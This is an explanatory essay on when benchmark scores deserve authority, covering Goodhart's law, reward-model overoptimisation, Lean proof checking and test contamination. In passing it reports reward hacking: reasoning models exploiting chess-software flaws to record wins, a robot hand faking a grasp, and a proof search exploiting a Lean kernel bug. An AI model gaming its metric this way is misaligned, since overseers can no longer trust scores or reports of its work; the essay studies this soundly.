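Defenders of pre-emption allow people to reject some of what experts tell them. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann's book defending the view is described on a Social Science Research Council site as taking experts' authority seriously "without exempting it from rational scrutiny by laypeople". The fact that an expert's judgement seems outrageous is not enough reason to reject it, since some outrageous judgements are true, but the article *Preemptive Authority* argues that the pre-emption view leaves laypeople with other grounds for rejecting some of them.

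At the release gate, evidence about the test plays a different role from evidence about the goal. If the company learns that the test questions leaked into the training data, this score is a poor guide, whatever the model is really like. Someone who accepts pre-emption can act on that, because it is a reason not to treat the score as an authority. A trial in which customers got bad results bears directly on the goal, so someone who accepts pre-emption would set it aside, while someone who holds the total evidence view would weigh it along with the score.

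Even so, the pre-emption view probably doesn't support the gate. The view applies to sources that are more reliable, and usually better informed, than the person consulting them. A doctor, for example, has seen the patient's rash and a thousand others. A benchmark score summarises answers to 500 questions, but the company may have watched 200 customers use the product. The company therefore probably has better evidence than the score of how well the product serves customers.

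### The argument against letting a score decide

The argument against treating a benchmark score as an authority is that the score differs from the goal, and the difference varies with how strongly the score is optimised. The people making the decision have other relevant information that could reveal this difference, and they discard it if they let the score settle the matter.

In nearly every benchmark, the score differs from the goal, but the difference can be too small to matter. If the goal is a program that converts dates between two calendars for the years 2000 to 2099, a tester can run it on all 36,525 dates. Passing that test is nearly the same as meeting the goal, so there is little reason to seek further evidence.

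A constant discrepancy would also do little damage. If every model did ten points worse with customers than on the test, the company could set its bar ten points higher and let the score decide. The argument therefore holds only if the discrepancy varies in ways that the score doesn't reveal. This happened with the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained. Past a certain point, a wider search made the answers worse, but a high rating looked the same before and after that point. Such effects will differ in frequency and size from one benchmark to another, so they have to be measured.

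People don't always have information beyond the score. A parent choosing a homework app may have only a public table of scores. Weighing all the evidence then means going by the score, so the argument against letting a score settle a decision doesn't apply. Companies are rarely in this position because they can run trials, read complaints and ask their developers what the model was trained on.

Suppose the tutoring company adds a short school trial, which goes well for 80% of systems that meet the goal and 30% of those that don't. Within each of these two groups, the trial result is independent of the test result. If the company launches only systems that pass the test and do well in the trial, its average gain rises from 0.175 to 0.29. After the developers have trained towards the test, adding the trial turns an average loss of 0.725 into a gain of 0.02. These figures leave out the cost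 of the trial, and an expensive trial might not be worth running while the test is still reliable.

The conclusion also assumes that decision-makers will use the extra information well, a premise people tend to leave out. They do in the calculation, because they follow the arithmetic, but a large body of research suggests that real experts often don't.

### Why simple rules often beat experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. They predicted outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending. In almost every study, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

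Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in 1979 that even formulas that gave every factor the same weight tended to outperform expert judgement. One he liked to cite predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. He thought the formulas did better because people are good at knowing which factors matter but bad at combining them. People weigh the same fact differently from day to day, while a formula always gives it the same weight.

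Experts who judge AI systems are similarly inconsistent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source software to review 47 changes written by people, without telling them who or what had written each one. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted about 68% of them. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, but a company that replaces its release gate with expert review should expect a lot of noise.

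Besides being inconsistent, people may want a particular answer. On release day the engineers are tired, the sales team has promised customers a date, and the manager's bonus may depend on meeting it. If the model falls short at 88%, somebody will argue that 88% is good enough. Raz gives similar reasons for accepting authority, including the danger of bias and weak resolve. If the threshold was fixed in advance, people who still want to ship at least have to break a rule openly.

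In the earlier example, suppose a committee uses the original test, before anyone trained towards it. The committee launches every system that passes, but wishful thinking leads it to launch half of those that fail as well. It would lose an average of about 0.41 per system, while the rule of launching only systems that pass gains 0.175. If this is what "weighing all the evidence" means in practice, the company should keep its gate.

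The objection is serious, but the formulas in Meehl's and Dawes's studies had advantages that a release gate usually lacks. Researchers had checked them against the outcome people cared about, such as whether a prisoner reoffended, while a company that picks a 90% threshold because it is a round number has made no such check. The formulas were also applied to people much like those the researchers had studied, whereas each new AI model comes from a somewhat different training process. And in most of the studies, nobody was trying to get a good result from the formula. Patients didn't know which answers would count as signs of recovery, but AI developers know the benchmark, and raising the score may be part of their job.

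A company can recover some of these advantages by keeping its test questions secret and occasionally checking that models with higher scores still serve customers better. Its gate then starts to resemble the formulas that outperformed the experts, and the company has more reason to follow it without argument.

Meehl also saw that a formula could miss something obvious. In his example, a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it is usually right, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many, so they should make them only for facts that are plain and decisive. This is very close to Raz's advice about clear cases. Leaked test questions would justify setting aside a benchmark score, but a feeling that the model "seems smarter than its score" would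 not.

The research supports fixed rules over unaided judgement, but it doesn't show that one number is better than several. Most of the formulas combined several factors. The tutoring company could decide in advance to give equal weight to the mathematics score, the result of the school trial and the rate of confident wrong answers, and to launch only if the total is high enough. That would protect it from its sales team about as well as a single threshold would, while using much more information.

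### When a test may settle the matter

Proof checking comes closest to a test that deserves authority. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, does the checking. If the goal is to know whether a theorem is true, a proof that the kernel accepts almost settles the question.

The probability that an invalid proof passes is close to zero, say one in a million. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially gave the proof a 1% chance of being valid should be about 99.99% confident after a pass. With evidence this strong, it makes almost no difference whether one weighs it or defers to it, because no other evidence is likely to outweigh it. Optimisation pressure also does much less harm here, because a candidate that passes is still a proof even if a thousand AI agents tried millions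 of candidates to find it.

The most prominent example is the November 2026 check of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, after volunteers had checked four things, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

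They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules had compiled and that the files taken from Mathlib matched the official copies byte for byte.

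After that, even a mathematician who had doubted the Riemann hypothesis for thirty years had no valid reason left to doubt it. The test had earned authority in Raz's sense. But most of the work went into making sure that the pass meant what it appeared to mean, and only the last of the four checks concerned the logic of the proof.

The largest remaining gap is between the formal statement and what people meant by it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. People would notice this mistake because Lean would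 never accept a proof of the statement, but they might not notice one that made the statement easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" would have been wrong about what the computer had checked.

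Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

People may also want to know whether the written proof of a theorem holds up, not just whether the theorem is true. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument. It finds that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Despite such a mismatch, a valid Lean proof still shows that a correctly stated theorem is true, but it is only evidence about whether the written argument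 holds up.

Even the kernel can fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a contradiction. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. So optimisation pressure isn't entirely harmless in this setting, because a powerful search for proofs can also find flaws in the checker.

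Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report, and by October Lean came with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction as long as the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) still calls this kernel "not bulletproof", since the software that compiles and runs it could have bugs. A false proof would now have to get past several checkers with different weaknesses, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed them.

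Automated tests for ordinary software are a little like Lean in that a computer runs them and nobody disputes the result. But they cover only a limited number of cases, and the software's maintainers want more from a change than that it passes them. METR, which compared the tests in one coding benchmark with maintainers' decisions, advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as "one piece of evidence, rather than as decisive".

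## What happens when systems are selected or trained for a high score

Few tests come as close to their goal as a proof checker does. Most benchmarks overrate some systems, and anyone who selects or trains for a high score will pick up more of these systems along with the good ones. A simple equation helps in working out how much harm this does:

M = G + D

M is the metric, G is how well a system meets the goal, measured on the same scale, and D is M minus G. If a system scores 3 points but is worth only 2, D is 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use this model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but write D as ξ. A buyer who cares about G sees only M, and how much they can infer about G from a high M depends on how D varies from one system to another, especially how often D is very large.

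### Four ways for a score and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for a high score also selects for a large difference between the score and the goal. If the tutoring company gives 50 models a short quiz, the winner is probably good at mathematics and probably also had a lucky set of questions, so it will tend to do worse on a second quiz. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it seems to be the easiest of the four types to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which in practice means expecting a result somewhat below the score.

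Extremal Goodhart happens when selection goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship between score and goal. They may have relied on a simple rule that is accurate enough only in ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change at some point. For example, if longer answers were always better in the examples a language model learned to grade from, it may keep giving higher marks for length after the extra words have stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that trained models wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

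Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts to raise a score and in doing so changes what the score depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Marks on two different tests were correlated partly because some students were better at taking tests, and the training weakens that correlation. A developer could do the same to a language model by drilling it in ruling out wrong options. Its scores on every multiple-choice benchmark would rise, but a high score would be weaker evidence of its knowledge of chemistry. This can happen without any of the model's abilities getting worse. In the extreme case, a teacher changes only the marks themselves.

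Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Suppose a supplier knows that a customer will buy whichever model scores highest on a coding benchmark, and the supplier would prefer to sell one that is cheap to run. It trains many versions and withholds the expensive ones that the benchmark overrates. Even if running costs were unrelated to overrating across all the versions, the overrated ones the customer sees are all cheap, so choosing by score now favours cheap models. Rewards can have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding the snakes.

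### When choosing by score is mostly harmless

Suppose that G and D both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent of each other. The average system has a G of 0 and a D of 0, the standard deviation of G is 1, and that of D is half as large. The expected goal value of a system that scores *m* is then

E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(D)] = *m* × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8*m*

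On average, four fifths of a system's lead over the average score is real and one fifth is luck.

The best of 10 random candidates has an average score of about 1.7 and an average value of about 1.4. The best of 100 scores 2.8 and has a value of 2.2, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.6 and has a value of 2.9. As the search widens, the score becomes more misleading, because the gap between score and value grows from about 0.3 to 0.7, but the value keeps rising. A buyer who could see G directly would get only about 3.2 from the same 1,000 candidates, so choosing by score secures about 89% of the possible gain.

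The candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, no matter how many candidates there are. The buyer only has to expect 2.9 instead of 3.6.

### When choosing by score does harm

Now suppose that the score equals the goal value for 99% of candidates. The other 1% are no better or worse than the rest, but they exploit a flaw in the test that adds 4 points to their score.

By the usual check, this is the better test of the two. The correlation between score and goal across all candidates is 0.93, compared with 0.89 in the mild case. The trouble appears only under strict selection:

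| Candidates kept, by score | Share that exploit the test | Mean score | Mean goal value | Mean goal value if none exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Top 1% | 85% | 4.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Top 0.1% | nearly all | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The figures for the top 1% are easy to check with 100,000 candidates, of which 1,000 exploit the test. A candidate needs a score of about 2.96 to be in the top 1,000. Only about 150 of the 99,000 ordinary candidates reach that score, and their average goal value is about 3.25. An exploiter needs a goal value of only −1.04 to reach it, and about 850 of the 1,000 do, with an average goal value of 0.27. The average goal value for the top 1,000 is therefore 0.15 × 3.25 + 0.85 × 0.27, or about 0.7. If a buyer tightened the selection from the top 10% to the top 1%, the average score would double,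 but the average goal value would fall by more than half.

Selecting even more strictly helps again. Nearly all the remaining candidates have the same 4 extra points, so the score ranks them by merit. But a buyer who rejects 99.9% of candidates ends up little better off than one who rejects 90%. The familiar pattern, in which results improve and then worsen as selection gets stricter, is therefore only one possibility. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

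### Heavy tails

The two examples differ mainly in how often a very large discrepancy occurs. In the mild case, a discrepancy of 4 points is eight standard deviations from the mean and practically never happens, while in the harmful case it happens once in a hundred. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially, as it does for incomes but not for heights. When D has a much heavier tail than G, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large discrepancy than from great merit.

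El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the highest-scoring candidates as selection becomes stricter. If G and D are both normal, the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If G lies between 0 and 1 and D follows an exponential distribution, the average goal value rises to a plateau. They call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further selection is useless but does no harm.

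If D instead follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average goal value rises at first as selection gets stronger, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection. This is a strong Goodhart effect, in which further selection does harm. Score and goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. A poor candidate needs a bigger discrepancy than a good one to pass the same threshold, and under a power law, the bigger the discrepancy needed, the further candidates who pass tend to exceed it. The poor candidates that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores.

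From this El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Even a correlation of 0.99 would not justify selecting fewer than about the top 14% of candidates. At 0.9, the limit is about half of all candidates, and safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

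These alarming figures depend on strong assumptions. The discrepancy has to be independent of the goal and follow a power law, and the goal has to be bounded, so that no candidate's goal value can match the largest errors. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 leaves a clearly positive correlation among the selected candidates until the buyer is choosing about one in 50 billion. If the goal has a heavy tail too, the trouble may start only under much stricter selection than the rule predicts. In one of the paper's examples, it began at around one candidate in four million, while the rule would have put the limit at one in 256. For the exploiters above, the rule would forbid anything stricter than the top 40%, but the average goal value keeps improving until about the top 5%. The rule is more useful for showing that a high correlation guarantees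 very little than for setting a limit on selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes will shift towards whatever the system shows them. They drew 100,000 values for one setting of the system and found a correlation of 0.8 between the designers' measure and users' real satisfaction. Yet the value that did best on the designers' measure achieved a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best value. They don't present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an ordinary modelling mistake can produce very large discrepancies when a system changes the people who use it.

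There is a little evidence about the tails of real metrics from reward models, which are language models that grade another model's answers during training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used two openly available reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random symbols and some written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. The researchers take light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors. They prove that strict selection works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, but they think real errors probably aren't independent.

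The discrepancy D is the score minus the goal value, so it can be enormous even though a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. For example, D is enormous for a system that scores 95% and then does extreme damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that the tail that matters may depend less on the metric than on how badly things can go.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

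Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They first let both be normal but correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal value still rises without limit as the score threshold goes up. Above a high threshold *m* it is approximately

E[G | M > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

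where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, this gives the factor of 0.8 from the mild case. If better systems tend to have smaller discrepancies, with a correlation of −0.4, the factor rises to 0.94. If better systems tend to have larger ones, with a correlation of 0.4, it falls to 0.73.

The effect on the buyer is smaller than these factors suggest, because the correlation also changes the spread of the scores. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates has a goal value of about 2.8 with the negative correlation, 2.9 when goal and discrepancy are independent, and 3.0 with the positive correlation.

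Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart effect. As the selection threshold rises, the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates shrinks to zero, yet the goal still approaches its maximum. Both can happen because candidates above a very high threshold have nearly the same score, which distinguishes them from the other candidates but not from one another. A company that finds no relationship between score and usefulness among five leading models therefore shouldn't conclude that the benchmark was useless for picking those five.

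In their second case, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, so that the worst systems tend to have the largest discrepancies. As the score threshold *m* rises, the expected goal value falls to zero, the lowest value it can take in this model. For high thresholds it is roughly proportional to 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *b* now stands for how quickly the tail thins out. If *b* is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal value to a quarter, and if *b* is 4, to an eighth. A lighter tail (a larger *b*) therefore makes things worse here, unlike in the independent case, because a large discrepancy of a given size indicates a worse system when the tail is lighter. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which systems have the large discrepancies as well as how heavy the tail is.

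Labels such as "benign" and "strong" describe what happens in the limit of infinitely strict selection, which can differ greatly from what a buyer experiences. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, the example with the 1% of exploiters has no Goodhart effect, because in the limit only exploiters remain and the score ranks them perfectly. A buyer who stopped at the top 1% would still get less than half the value available at the top 10%.

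Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. People can't write down everything they want from such a system, so any proxy leaves many aspects of its behaviour unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. People also can't know the tail of D without knowing G, so they can't tell in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

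A high correlation cannot rule out the strong effect, but that doesn't make the strong effect the default. Not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to assume it is heavy, and the few tails that researchers have measured look light. Developers can also look for the turning point during training or selection by periodically measuring the goal in another way. Cobbe and colleagues found their verifier's turning point this way because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. A second measure is much harder to get for a goal such as sound medical advice, so the strong effect is a more serious concern there.

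### The 2022 experiments on reward models

Selection chooses among existing candidates, while training creates new ones, which may exploit the metric in ways that none of the original candidates did. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the experiments that shaped most later work on this problem. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model is trained to predict their preferences. A language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgement. Developers had often seen answers get worse when they trained too hard against the reward model, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because that would have required a very large number of human judgements.

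Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the people with another model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to represent the true goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had actually improved.

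They applied pressure in two ways, through reinforcement learning and through best-of-*n* sampling, in which the proxy picks its favourite of *n* answers, as the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did. To put a number on the pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. It is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gold scores well:

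best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. (This α is unrelated to the share of candidates in the rule of thumb.) At low pressure the α term dominates and the answers improve. The β term grows faster, so the gold score peaks and then falls while the proxy's rating keeps rising.

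For best-of-*n*, the improvement peaks at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, *d* has risen only to about 3.2 and the improvement has fallen to 1.16. Overoptimisation by selection is slow in this example because *d* grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *n*. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers and then checked it with up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to results they already had.

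Larger proxy reward models delayed the harm, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues later proved that such a penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, because a model can get an enormous average reward from a few very rare outputs while otherwise barely changing.

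If regressional Goodhart with normal errors were the only effect, the goal should have kept rising with the proxy, as in the mild case above, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the α term's shortfall from the proxy's rating mainly to regressional effects, and the β term mainly to extremal ones, which arise as the answers become unlike the proxy's training data. Fresh comparisons should therefore help with the extremal effects but not the regressional ones. By their formula, splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, which fits the diminishing returns from retraining that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes.

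### What newer studies add

Gao and colleagues studied the gap between a proxy and the labels from an artificial gold model, which cannot show whether people would have liked the answers. Their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could. This caveat matters more now. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess program, often exploited flaws in the game's software to record a win.

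*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares how accurate a judge is with how useful it is for training models in creative writing. The judges are language models that pick the better of two stories, either after reasoning in writing or immediately. The reference judge, called the gold judge, has 32 billion parameters. It was trained on Reddit votes for stories and agreed with such votes on 79% of new pairs. On a fixed test of agreement with the gold judge, smaller judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size than those that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, writing models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score.

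One run shows the familiar rise and fall. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging was used to train a writer of the same size. The gold judge's rating of that writer rose to 803, then dropped to 501. By the same point, a writer trained with an ordinary model that had no special training as a judge had reached 542. In another experiment, a version of the judge with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed test was more useful for training than a later version with 82.3%. That accuracy is itself a benchmark score, and a developer who used it to choose between the two versions would have picked the less useful one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a possible reason. It argues that a reward model needs to be accurate among the best answers, and that an average over all answers can hide errors there.

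More pressure to score high sometimes improved the results. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the constraint that kept the writer close to its starting point, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest. The writer had probably not yet reached the point where further change does harm, and a developer who had tightened the constraint as a precaution would have lost most of the gain.

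The same study also gives good reason to distrust its gold judge. In one of the runs with a judge that answered at once, 94% of the stories at the writer's peak began with the same line. Few readers would call that good writing, though each story may have been fine on its own. When a different, larger model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it picked those from judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold judge appeared to favour the judges that answered at once, but it also answers at once and comes from the same family of models, so it may just score stories in a similar way.

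It is still unclear whether more capable models overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. In the creative writing study, with judges that reasoned first, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 130 of training and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier work. More capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, but with another training method, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

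The amount of preference data has a clearer effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory says that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log C, K)

where C is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is smaller than log C, the developer is leaving some improvement unclaimed. If K is larger, the data can't support the extra pressure and the developer risks overoptimising. For the smallest proxy, the predicted growth with C fitted the peak gold scores very well, explaining 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm did nearly as well at 99.0%, but growth in direct proportion to the data explained only 57.1%. Leaving constants aside, doubling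 a set of 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 3%. Data therefore makes stronger optimisation safer, but at a rapidly rising price.

Aouad and colleagues still use a model to stand for the goal. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead use human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Several people had rated each text, so one person's ratings could serve as the proxy and the average of the others' as the goal. In Gao and colleagues' notation, they predict an improvement of A*d* + B*d*², the same form as the curve for best-of-*n*. A depends on how closely the proxy correlates with the goal. B depends largely on how good the texts are towards the extremes of the proxy's ratings, so two proxies that are equally correlated with the goal can lead to different results.

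Estimating A and B from 30% of the texts predicted the improvement on the remaining 70% better than using A alone. A developer could therefore have a few hundred answers rated several times each and forecast the improvement before optimising anything. The researchers checked the forecast only for very weak optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.10, whereas picking the better of two answers already amounts to 0.19.

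## Ways a score can rise without the goal being reached

The researchers who studied reward models could watch the discrepancy grow because they had a second measure of the goal, which people reading a table of benchmark scores usually lack. A ten-point rise since last year often means that the model is better at the goal, but a score can also rise in ways that do little for the goal. These ways differ in who is responsible, how an evaluator can detect them and how many points they add.

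### Contamination

Contamination can happen without dishonesty. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, including test questions that people have posted in papers, forums and copies of datasets. A model trained on a question may remember the answer, which raises its score on the leaked questions but not on new ones.

If a share *f* of the questions leaked and the model now gets all of those right, a score of *p* rises by *f*(1 − *p*). With a fifth of the questions leaked, a model that would have scored 60% gets 68%, and one that would have scored 90% gets 92%. Such leaks raise weak models' scores most, which makes them look closer to the strong ones than they are.

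The simplest leak is an exact copy, which a developer can find by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. A paraphrase is harder to find. Someone might rewrite the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips to say that she found buyers for four dozen in April and for half that number in May. The answer is still 72, but the two versions share almost no phrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites research showing that a search for matching text can miss paraphrased test items. The paper also describes an indirect leak, in which developers train on a dataset derived from the benchmark.

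A thorough check for leaked test material has to compare meanings as well as words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The check left out the reference answers, so it could not have detected an answer that leaked without its question.

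Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data for benchmark questions, because they don't have the data. They can instead compare the model's scores on questions written before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends. The model can't have memorised questions written after that date.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 400 competition problems published before its cut-off and 68% of 400 published after it. The standard error of the difference is

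√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 400 )

or about 3.1 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is very unlikely to be luck. But the newer problems might just be harder. To find out, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If the older model solves 60% of the first set and 55% of the second, difficulty probably explains about 5 of the 12 points. That leaves 7 points, with a standard error of about 4.7 if all four results are independent. The evidence for contamination looked overwhelming and is now fairly weak, and the evaluator needs more problems.

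### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a score by training on the same kind of questions as the test, without using any of the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, stress that this is not malpractice. Some developers add question-and-answer material to the first stage of training. Others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results. Both are sensible ways to make a model more useful.

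The trouble comes when people compare models, because one that has practised the format more can score higher without knowing more.

To measure this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Models that use more computing power in training tend to score higher, so the researchers had to allow for that before comparing older models with newer ones. They fitted the equation

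A = α max(0, log C − *c*) + θN + *r*

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in the first stage of training and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Below a threshold *c*, models only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

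The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

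A second experiment used only older models. Copies trained for the benchmarks beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the gap between new and old models. The difference disappeared after both groups were trained further in this way.

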